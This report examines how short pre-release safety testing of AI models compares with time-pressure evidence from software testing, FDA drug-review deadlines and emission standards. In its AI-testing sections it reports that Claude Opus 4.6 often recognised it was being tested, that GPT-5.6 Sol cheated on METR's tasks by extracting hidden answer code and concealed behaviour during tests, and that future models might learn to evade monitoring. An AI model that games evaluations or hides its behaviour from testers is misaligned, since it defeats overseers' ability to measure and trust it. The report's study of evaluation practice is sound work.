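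The Phi summaries are weak evidence against neglect. If anything, they suggest that the legal exemption matters. California did not exempt older models that were still fairly recent, and Microsoft was documenting models from 2023 within weeks of the deadline. The EU gave older models two more years to comply, and few companies are known to have published EU summaries for them early.

However, the Californian deadline did not produce very informative documents. Asked whether it had trained Phi-2 on personal data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". It confirmed that it had used public datasets but did not provide the list that the EU template calls for, although it named two of them elsewhere in the form. A law can therefore make a company revisit an old model without making the company examine it closely. Documentation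 also takes less work than testing, so a company that fills in a form for a two-year-old model would not necessarily spend weeks re-evaluating it.

### Testing older models after release

There is little public evidence that developers go back to old models just to run new safety tests on them. They may test an old model as a baseline for judging a new one, but the purpose is to decide whether to release the new model, and a worrying score for the old one may lead to no action.

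The best recent study of older models after release, Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), concerns fairness rather than safety. Facchini asked language models to act as venture capital investors. Each model read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Facchini kept the pitch the same and changed the founder's name and university, so any difference in the decisions had to come from the founder's apparent gender, origin or education. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and repeated it in September and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in all.

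Only one of the four models from the first round could still be tested in the same way a year later. The developers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the channel Facchini had used. The fourth still had the same name, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities was about four fifths of its 2025 size. A company can change a model's safety filters or default settings without changing its name, so a test result can go out of date while the model is still on sale.

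The replacements for the retired models also favoured founders from elite universities, but to a different degree, and in one case through a different part of the decision. Testing a successor therefore gives some idea of how the older model behaved, but can't replace testing the older model itself. Facchini's experiment covers one kind of bias in one kind of decision, and the results may not apply to other behaviour, such as whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

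Facchini also found that developers give between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model. In both cases Facchini could check, the developer gave less notice than it had promised. This makes it hard to plan retesting. New York City, for example, lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, but no developer in the study promised customers that much notice, so an employer could commission an audit in January and find in April that the model behind the tool has been retired.

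Retirement therefore reduces the danger from an old model but also ends most research on it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models they need for continuing and comparative studies. It says it is keeping the weights and hopes to make past models available again one day. By contrast, anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can test that same model years later with better methods, but nobody can make every user stop running it if the results are bad.

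## What shorter testing time does: testers' reports and experiments

Outside experts had months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. Since late 2024, most outside testers whose access periods are public have had between three working days and three weeks with a new model. Testing periods seem to have become shorter, but the timing doesn't match any AI law. Experiments on ordinary software give some idea of what testers lose when they have less time.

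### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025 testers complained that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

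GPT-4's testers had up to six months. According to one source cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, they discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months. A one-week test might well have missed those capabilities. A week may still be enough for some later models, because GPT-4's testers had to work out what to look for, and testers can now check for the same abilities on the first day. Short testing is more worrying for abilities that no earlier model had, since nobody has a ready-made test for them.

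The sources also complained that testing had become shallower. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests can involve fine-tuning, or training the model further on specially prepared data, to see how dangerous it could become. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee criticised the company for testing "checkpoints", versions saved before training is finished, instead of the model that customers would get.

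OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said there was no agreed standard for fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and disclosed its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The sources blamed competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. No law in Britain or the United States required the tests, as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* pointed out, and the EU's duties would not apply for months. OpenAI released o3, the model at the centre of the report, on 16 April 2025, 15 weeks before the EU's cut-off date. The company could have given testers three more months and still qualified for the exemption, so the deadline can't explain why they had only days.

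### How long outside testers had

The table gives published figures that make the anonymous complaints easier to weigh. It combines two of METR's own reports with a list that miclchen compiled from system cards and testers' reports. miclchen used an AI model to do the research and checked only some entries by hand. Besides METR, the testers include Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

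| Model and release | Outside tester | Time with the model | Version tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began 7 months before release | Not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | A February checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Various experts | About 10 weeks before release, then 6 more after it | Several checkpoints |
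| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft | "Several weeks" | Several checkpoints |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | An early version (UK AISI) |
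| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | An earlier checkpoint for some of the work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; a week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; a week | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | METR | Not stated | The final version |

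These figures partly support the claim that testing time fell. The large drop came between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview in September, well before the Financial Times report. METR's time with OpenAI's models then grew, from 6 days for o1-preview to at least 15 for o3. Some testers said they had only days to examine o3, while METR had two or three weeks, so access evidently varied a great deal between testers.

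The table isn't a representative sample, because many developers use outside testers without disclosing how long the testers had. Microsoft was also hardly an independent tester of GPT-5, since it is OpenAI's largest investor. The periods in the table cover only outside testing. OpenAI described its own safety evaluations of GPT-4.5 as extensive, and its staff may have worked on the model for much longer than METR's seven days. Developers probably do most of the testing themselves, but there is much less public information about how long they spend on it.

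Some testing is also no longer timed to launches. METR's evaluation of GPT-4o came out in August 2024, almost three months after the model, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The same page lists two broader assessments of risks at AI companies in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. A longer assessment that isn't tied to a launch can cover questions that a one-week test has no time for, but it may find a problem only after people have begun using the model.

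### Testing periods around the legal dates

The shortest testing periods did not fall just before legal deadlines. METR had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, more than five months before the EU's first duties for such models began. Microsoft had several weeks with GPT-5, which came out five days after those duties began. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, when no deadline was near. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice".

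The pattern around California's law doesn't look like a deadline effect either. UK AISI had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5, starting on 13 November 2025. Anthropic launched the model on 24 November, although it could have waited another month and still launched before the law took effect. The shortest testing period in the table, three working days for Claude Opus 4.6, came about five weeks after the law took effect.

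The EU duties don't seem to have given outside testers more time either. Eight months after the duties began, SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5, although OpenAI had signed the code of practice, whose guideline is at least 20 business days. Testing periods may have lengthened only after fines became possible in August 2026, but miclchen's list ends in April 2026.

A small effect of the legal dates could easily go unnoticed because there are so few models and each has different testers. A change of two or three days would not show up when one institute has three working days with a model and another has a week with the same one.

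### What the testers could not do

Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic launched the model without it on 5 February 2026. Apollo had received one checkpoint on 24 January and another two days later. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests might not have continued elsewhere. Apollo declined because it expected the experiments needed to settle this question to take a significant amount of time. This is the clearest case in which a short testing period led to a missing result.

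METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had several limits, and more time would not have removed all of them. METR did not assess whether the model had harmful goals. It also left out most of the risk that a model might sabotage work inside an AI company, because a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer. It could not complete a fair comparison of different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, though more days would have helped with this. METR also relied on several assurances from OpenAI, for example that training had not encouraged the model to hide its reasoning, and did not verify them independently. More days would not have helped here, because METR could check the assurances only with access to OpenAI's records and systems.

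A tester may be able to conclude little even from the final version of a model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to METR (2026), its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

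METR still judged the model unlikely to pose the most serious risks, partly because OpenAI shared other test scores and records of incidents inside the company. It warned that a later model might simply have learned to evade monitoring, and that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out. Callahan reports in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Apollo and UK AISI also found evidence that the model concealed its behaviour during tests.

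All these reports warrant some caution. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers had to approve what it published. METR says the lawyers' review did not change its conclusions, but it also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What automation speeds up

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times depends on how much of the testing can be automated. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, combined automated and human work. The model attempted 170 tasks, most of them in software. A developer or tester can rerun them on the next model with little extra work.

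People still had to interpret the results. METR used an AI monitor to look for cheating, then changed the scores of clear cases by hand. Its staff also read many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks. Removing these raised the model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. An automated system reporting only the first figure would have understated the model's time horizon by about a fifth.

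A simple formula shows how far automation can shorten a test. Let A be the days of work that computers can do, s the factor by which automation speeds it up, and H the days of work that only people can do. If the two parts follow one another, the total is

T = A/s + H

Suppose the automated part (A) takes 20 days and the human work (H) takes 10. Making the automated part ten times faster reduces the total from 30 days to 12, but no increase in computer speed could reduce it below 10. A developer that wants the results in a week must therefore add people, do some of the human work beforehand, or leave some of it out.

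H has probably shrunk since GPT-4, because testers can reuse methods that they once had to invent, and AI models now do part of the reading and grading. Some of the drop in testing time from months to weeks may therefore be a gain in efficiency. The gain is smallest for new kinds of danger. Fine-tuning tests need special data and outside experts, and Apollo would have had to design new experiments for Claude Opus 4.6.

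### Experiments on software testers

*More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) studied 130 students on a software testing course at Aalto University in Finland, who tested ordinary software with or without a time limit. In the first year, 79 students had two hours to look for defects in jEdit, a text editor. In the second, 51 students had no time limit and took 9.87 hours on average. The researchers had inserted 24 defects in the features that both groups tested, and the program also contained real defects.

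In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 54 students, most of whom took part twice. The students reviewed written requirements for a cash machine or an online shop, recorded the mistakes they found, and outlined tests for the finished product. Students in the time-pressure group earned more course credit for finishing sooner, though nobody had a fixed time limit. Their score was multiplied by 1.8 if they took five minutes, by 1 if they took 45, and by 0.2 if they took 85.

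| Task and condition | Defects found per person | Defects found per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing jEdit, two-hour limit | 7.58 | 3.79 |
| Testing jEdit, no limit | 11.28 | 1.14 |
| Reviewing requirements, reward for speed | 4.32 | 5.90 |
| Reviewing requirements, no reward for speed | 4.77 | About 4.3 |

In both experiments, each person under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per hour. In the second, the difference in defects per person could have been due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The quality of the students' test outlines hardly differed.

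The two measures diverge because testers find the obvious defects first. In the jEdit experiment, the two-hour testers found 3.79 defects an hour. If the other group had found defects at the same rate in its first two hours, it would have found only 3.7 more in its remaining 7.87 hours, or 0.47 an hour. Stopping early therefore raises a tester's hourly rate even if the tester works no better. A company that measures its testing by problems found per day will see the figure improve when it cuts the schedule, even as more problems reach its customers.

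The loss also falls mainly on defects that are hard to find. Suppose a tester has a chance p of noticing a certain defect in any given hour. The chance of finding it within t hours is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

For an obvious defect with p at 50%, cutting the time from ten hours to two reduces the chance of finding it by a quarter, from 99.9% to 75%. For an obscure defect with p at 2%, the chance falls by nearly four fifths, from 18% to 4%.

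A company can make up for short testing periods by using more testers. Mäntylä and Itkonen combined their students' results at random and found that five testers working two hours each would together find 19.32 different defects on average, 71% more than one unhurried tester found in about the same total time. Different people notice different defects, and each new tester starts with the ones they find easiest. But someone has to sort out the duplicate reports, and even 40 two-hour testers found only about 41 of the roughly 54 known defects.

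Differences between the two groups weaken the jEdit comparison. The groups came from different years, and the hurried students worked in a supervised classroom while the others worked on their own and reported their own hours. Both experiments also used students, though Mäntylä and colleagues cite an earlier study of 179 professional auditors, who likewise did more work per hour under pressure but less in total.

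### Evidence from whole projects

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured actual results, nine found that at least moderate pressure made work more efficient, and two found the opposite. Nine found that quality fell, and three found weak evidence that it rose. The reviewers suspect that quality falls mainly because people spend less time on the work, rather than because pressure makes them worse at it.

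In one experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, people writing database queries under time pressure worked no faster and got fewer right. A query is useless unless it's correct, so a hurried worker can't save time by completing only the easy part. Time pressure may also do more harm in difficult work. At a telecom company, it was the root cause of 40% of all defects but 70% of those in algorithms.

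In real companies, people on a tight schedule drop tasks as well as work faster. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) describes several studies in which developers skipped code reviews, tests or documentation as a deadline approached. When the makers of the Firefox browser moved to faster releases, they hired extra testers but checked less of the existing program for new faults, according to Mäntylä and colleagues. The review reports that the total number of bugs did not rise, but the number of serious bugs, or "showstoppers", did.

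### How far the results apply to AI

Some AI testing closely resembles the jEdit experiment. When testers try to get a model to answer forbidden questions, they want to find as many weaknesses as possible, and each person will try different tricks. So a large team can make up for a short testing period. Microsoft used more than 70 experts to test GPT-5, which the experiments suggest is a sensible way to use limited time.

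The comparison is weaker for dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. A student testing a text editor knows what it should do, and can see when its search function misses a word. There is no complete description of what a language model can do, so if it fails to plan a cyberattack, the tester has to decide whether it lacks the ability, needs better tools, or is holding back. The researchers could also calculate the share of jEdit's known defects that each group found, but an AI tester doesn't know how many dangers remain.

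Preparation makes the difference larger. The students could start looking for defects at once, but an AI tester may need days to build an experiment before it produces any results. If an experiment takes ten days to design and run, none of five teams with three days each can finish it, even though they have 15 days in total. Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl found in *How many individuals to use in a QA task* that the best number of testers depends on how the chance of finding each defect changes with time. This favours giving fewer teams longer access when dangers take long preparation to reveal, which is one argument for rules that guarantee testers a minimum period.

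In the experiments, a spelling mistake in a menu also counted the same as a fault that destroyed a file. In AI safety, a single discovery can matter more than a hundred others, so missing a few defects per person could be trivial or disastrous. Drug regulators can at least count the serious problems that emerge after approval. For AI, researchers could plant a hidden dangerous behaviour in a model and give some teams three days to find it and others four weeks. The studies that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed all concern ordinary software, and none includes such a comparison.

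## Drug approvals under review deadlines

The evidence on hurried safety reviews is better for medicines than for software. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target times for deciding on new drugs. Approvals cluster just before these deadlines, and some researchers have found that drugs approved then later have more safety problems. FDA researchers dispute the finding about safety problems.

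### The user-fee law of 1992

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and patient groups and drug companies complained about the wait. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that cover part of the cost of reviews. In return, the FDA promised that by 1997 it would act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications within six (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007, *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*). Priority drugs are those that treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy or improve significantly on existing ones. A 1997 law shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in stages.

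The fees helped the FDA hire more reviewers. Its drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Because the law introduced deadlines and paid for more staff at the same time, a simple comparison of drugs approved before and after 1992 can't separate the two effects.

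The FDA pays no fine for missing a deadline, but Congress must renew the fee programme every five years and could refuse if the agency missed its goals. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has led much of this research, thinks reviewers worry more about criticism. He told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error* that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. Once the deadline has passed, the drug can no longer count towards the 90% target, so the agency has less reason to hurry.

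### Approvals just before the deadline

In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined when the FDA approved new drugs between 1950 and 2004 and what happened to those drugs later. According to Harvard Magazine, the FDA's approval rate in the final two months before a deadline was 3.4 times its rate during the rest of the review, and 2.7 times its rate in the two months that followed. There was no such pattern in the four decades before the law that set the deadlines.

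These comparisons come from a survival model, which estimates the chance of approval in each month among drugs still waiting. Suppose 100 drugs are waiting at the start of month six and the FDA approves 40 of them that month. The approval rate, or hazard, is 40%. If the FDA approves six of the remaining 60 in month seven, the rate is 10%. Raw counts would be misleading because fewer drugs are left to approve as time goes on.

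Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with 1,034 drugs approved up to 2008. In simplified form, their model for the approval rate in month t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX + γₜL)

where h₀(t) is the usual rate for that month of review, X stands for other influences such as staff numbers and the company applying, and L is 1 for drugs reviewed under a deadline and 0 for earlier ones. The quantity exp(γₜ) is then the approval rate in month t under the deadline, divided by the rate in the same month of review before the law. The table shows this ratio around each deadline.

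| Type of drug and review clock | Two months before deadline month | Deadline month | One month after | Two months after | Three months after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 1.5 | 9.7 |
| Standard, 12 months (1992 law) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard, 10 months (1997 law) | 0 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

The FDA rarely approved drugs within six months before 1992, so a high ratio in month six partly reflects faster reviews in general. But a general speedup can't explain why the ratio is eight times higher in month six than in month four. The best evidence that deadlines cause the bunching is that it shifted when the standard deadline went from 12 months to 10. The ratio for month 10 rose from 0.4 to 7.8, and the ratio for month 12 fell from 11.7 to 3.8.

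The drop in approvals after the deadline is less clear. Priority approvals were still frequent in month seven, and under the 10-month clock the difference between month 10 and the next two months could be due to chance. Approvals in all three rows also rise again three months after the deadline, probably because the FDA can extend a review by three months when a company submits major new data, which creates a second deadline.

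Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said in 2008 that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before their review deadlines, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

### Safety problems after approval

Carpenter and colleagues divided the 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004 into those approved in the last two months before a deadline and the rest, then compared the safety of the two groups. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

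KFF Health News reported that 14 of the 97 drugs approved near the deadline (14%) had such problems, compared with 7 of the other 216 (3%).

A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on the approval dates of very few drugs, so small errors in those dates could change the conclusion. If regulators had actually approved four of the 14 problem drugs outside the two-month window, the rates would be 10 out of 93 (11%) and 11 out of 220 (5%), and the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

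### The dispute over the data

The FDA disputed the study's data as soon as it appeared, saying that its own records of approval times differed from Carpenter's and that it could not reproduce his numbers. Three FDA staff, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, set out the criticism in the *New England Journal of Medicine* later in 2008. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug evaluation, also rejected the idea that deadlines affect safety. She called them "guidelines" and said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready. A spokesman said managers were allowed to miss a deadline if necessary.

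Part of the disagreement may come from when each side starts counting review time. Carpenter's team counted from the company's first application. If the FDA rejects a drug and the company applies again, the new application can have its own deadline, so the agency might count an approval as on time that Carpenter's team would count as months late. That would help explain how Throckmorton could put the vast majority of approvals near a deadline when the 2008 study put fewer than a third there.

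The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues shows which of the original findings held up in their later data. It covers 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, though its safety alert records cover only 247 drugs. The table compares drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with all other drugs in the study. The 95% ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Later problem | Estimate for drugs approved near the deadline | 95% range |
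| --- | --- | --- |
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stopped selling a dose or form of the drug | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For rare events, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities. The ranges are wide because few drugs had these problems. Near-deadline approval might multiply the odds of withdrawal by anywhere from 1.5 to 30. The 2008 study also found that companies more often stopped selling a dose or form of a drug approved near its deadline, but in the 2012 data that difference could be due to chance.

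In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged these results too. They said that the 2012 data contained "several clear errors" and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added variables, the relationship between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They work for the agency whose decisions are in question, but they also have the best access to its records. A result that disappears after limited corrections was fragile, though with so few withdrawals, a real effect could also fail to reach statistical significance.

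A team at Yale University, led by Joseph Ross, later found a similar association. According to Drug Discovery Trends, the team studied all 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 and followed them until February 2017. Products approved near a deadline had significantly more safety events, Patient Care Online reported, as did biological products, psychiatric drugs and products with accelerated approval. The study supports Carpenter's finding with work by different researchers, but it covers many of the same drugs. It also used a broader measure of safety problems than withdrawals alone. Of the 123 safety events, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications and three were withdrawals.

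### Whether difficult drugs explain the difference

A drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review and also cause more harm later. If so, drugs approved near the deadline could have more problems even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues (2012) tried to rule this out by controlling for the disease each drug treats, whether it had priority status, how many drugs for the disease already existed and how many drugs the company had brought to market before. They also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. The estimates varied somewhat with the method, but no version showed significantly fewer problems among near-deadline drugs.

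Carpenter and colleagues (2007) found that drugs approved near the deadline had substantially different records from both those approved very early and those approved after it. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that difficult drugs take longer to review. If that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should have the most problems.

Comparing drugs approved before and after the deadline doesn't settle whether the deadline makes approved drugs less safe, because the two groups can differ in more than review time. The FDA can meet its deadline by rejecting an application and telling the company what to fix. The company may then run another trial or propose a lower dose, and win approval a year later. A drug approved late may be safer because its maker had to improve the evidence. The studies also leave out drugs that the FDA never approved, so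 they can't show whether the deadline makes reviewers reject more drugs, safe or unsafe.

The 2012 team also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved at the same stage of review before the law existed. The near-deadline drugs again had more problems. However, approval within a year was unusually fast in the 1980s, so drugs approved that quickly were probably simple cases. Under the deadline, the FDA also approves many complicated drugs within a year, so the difference in problems may partly reflect how complicated the drugs were.

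Later FDA research supports the idea that some drugs are riskier from the start. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found more serious problems among priority drugs and those that already had a boxed warning at approval. Other easily counted features of the review generally did not predict these problems. The researchers concluded that reviewers might not be able to prevent later problems using the data they currently receive. According to RAPS, a news site for regulatory professionals, they also said that doctors accept more inherent risk from priority drugs because those drugs treat more serious diseases.

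The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Researchers can easily count the drugs that had priority status, but they cannot easily count problems that a reviewer might notice with another month, such as an unexplained pattern of liver damage in one group of trial patients.

### How a hurried review could do harm

Even when the FDA is right to approve a drug, it can make dangerous mistakes about the dose, the approved uses or the warnings on the label, which it usually decides at the end of the review. If it runs out of time, it may fail to warn doctors not to prescribe the drug with a certain other medicine.

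FDA staff described this kind of pressure in a government inspector's 2003 survey, quoted in the 2012 study. They said they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspector reported a "rush to finalize drug labels". Carpenter's team also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees about fewer drugs after the deadlines began. Drugs approved near the deadline may have been the least likely to go to a committee, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the team's two models.

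The choice of safety measure also matters. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, argue against relying on withdrawals, because they are rare and can have causes other than a drug's safety. For example, a company might keep selling a risky cancer drug that has no substitute but withdraw an equally risky painkiller. Boxed warnings are more common, but a new one doesn't always mean the review was bad. Doctors may have started giving the drug to types of patients that the trials left out, or the FDA may have become quicker to issue warnings.

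Begosh and colleagues, who included FDA staff, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This is compatible with Carpenter's result, because the extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadlines made some of them worse. But it means that the evidence against deadlines does not show that the law as a whole made drugs more dangerous. Carpenter told reporters that nobody could point to a single drug and say another two months would have made the difference.

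### December, month-ends and holidays

Regulators also hurry before dates that no law sets. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied 3,312 drug approvals in the United States between 1980 and 2016. They also studied 4,871 approvals up to 2014 in Japan, China, South Korea, Britain, Germany, France, Spain and Portugal, and by the EU's central agency. December accounted for 15% of American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with an average of 7% to 8% for each other month. The last third of each month also had about 50% more approvals than either of the other two thirds.

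Approvals rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in Asia in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had this effect in the other region. Legal deadlines can't explain the December surge, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's annual reporting can't explain it either, because its reporting year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials like to finish pending work before a natural break.

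Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and the EU. For drugs approved in the last ten days of a month, the increase was about 24% in the United States and 8% in the EU. In years when December's share of approvals was nine percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10% more reports. This is consistent with a backlog leading to hastier reviews.

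Cohen and colleagues checked two other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, which suggests that officials were not saving the hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies also did not seem to be timing their applications to take advantage of lax reviews in December. The researchers used application dates to work out which American drugs were due for a decision in December, and those drugs did not have significantly more side-effect reports than others. The excess appeared only among drugs that the FDA approved in December.

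The side-effect data have a serious weakness, however. A drug can get more reports simply because more people take it. Cohen and colleagues found similar results after allowing for the number of prescriptions, but some of their estimates are hard to explain as effects of a rush. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more than twice as many reports as others. Those approved in the week before Lunar New Year had about two thirds more reports of deaths and serious harm, a statistically significant difference, although the FDA has no reason to hurry before that holiday. The FDA approves few drugs in any single week, so one or two widely used ones could produce such a result. The December estimate is based on far more drugs, but the same problem could affect it to a lesser degree.

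Their estimate of deaths deserves similar caution. About 77 drugs a year were approved in December in the United States and the EU. A typical drug had about 1,200 reports of side effects, so 20% more for each December drug adds about 18,500 reports. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involved a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions raised the total to as many as 9,000. The calculation counts every extra report as harm that a more careful review would have prevented, but a report only records a suspicion that the drug was responsible.

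The researchers could not measure how much patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are generally too cautious, a quicker review could prevent more deaths than it causes. Even then, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it would make little sense to lower the standard only for drugs that happen to reach the end of their review in December.

### A reviewer's clock and a developer's deadline

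The FDA's review deadlines put pressure on the regulator rather than the drug company. The company has normally finished its main human trials, which typically take five to ten years, before it applies, so the deadline can't shorten them. It can only reduce the time that officials spend reading the results, which may run to 100,000 pages, asking questions and writing the label. A cut-off date in an AI law puts pressure on the developer, who could cut testing to release a model before that date.

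Outside AI testers are closer to the FDA's reviewers, because someone else decides how long they have. The table compares all three positions.

| | FDA reviewer | AI developer before a cut-off date | Outside AI tester before a launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the deadline | Congress and the FDA | Legislators | Usually the developer |
| Work still to do | Check the evidence and write the label | Finish the model, test it and add safeguards | Design and run new tests, then interpret them |
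| Most likely loss under pressure | Discussion, expert advice and careful warnings | Testing or planned features | Experiments that take a long time to prepare |
| Result of missing the deadline | The company keeps waiting | The developer loses the exemption | The model usually launches anyway |

The difference in the last row limits what the drug studies can predict about AI. The FDA can withhold a drug until it is satisfied, so a reviewer who wants to meet the target has to make a decision and may approve too readily. Most AI testers can't withhold a model, so time pressure on them is more likely to lead to missing results than to mistaken approvals. Results were missing in the case of Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6.

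The drug evidence would apply more directly if an AI regulator or certifier had to approve a model by a deadline. Reviewers could feel the same pressure from companies and investors, and people would notice a late decision immediately but might not discover a missed danger for years. The proposed American review period for advanced models does not involve such an approval.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI testing. The studies of formal deadlines concern the last two months of reviews that lasted six months to a year. Some AI testers have had only days in total and must build their experiments in that time, so losing a week could do more damage to an AI evaluation than to a drug review. But an AI developer can change a model's safeguards soon after a problem appears, while a drug company can't undo liver damage in people who have already taken its product.

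Cohen and colleagues' findings about heavy workloads may be more relevant to AI than the FDA's exact deadlines. A few institutes test models for all the leading companies. When launches cluster, as they did in September 2026, these institutes could have several models to test at once, even when no legal deadline is near. The FDA's trouble with labels also has a counterpart in AI. A tester who gets the last results the day before launch may still report a dangerous ability, but has little time to work out with the developer which safeguards are needed.

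## Vehicles and power plants before new emission standards

Emission standards are more like the AI Act's cut-off dates than drug review deadlines are, because they apply to new vehicles and power plants and largely exempt existing ones. American trucking companies probably rushed to buy trucks before a standard took effect in 2007, though researchers disagree about how many they bought. European carmakers sold off old stock before a new test became mandatory in 2018, then ran short of approved cars. Owners of American power plants put off investments that might have ended the plants' exemption, but this had little measurable effect on pollution.

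### The 2007 truck standard

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the standard in 2001, so buyers had about six years' notice. New diesel engines for heavy trucks had to emit 90% less soot, and the limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, fell by more than 90% in stages up to 2010. The standard did not apply to trucks already on the road.

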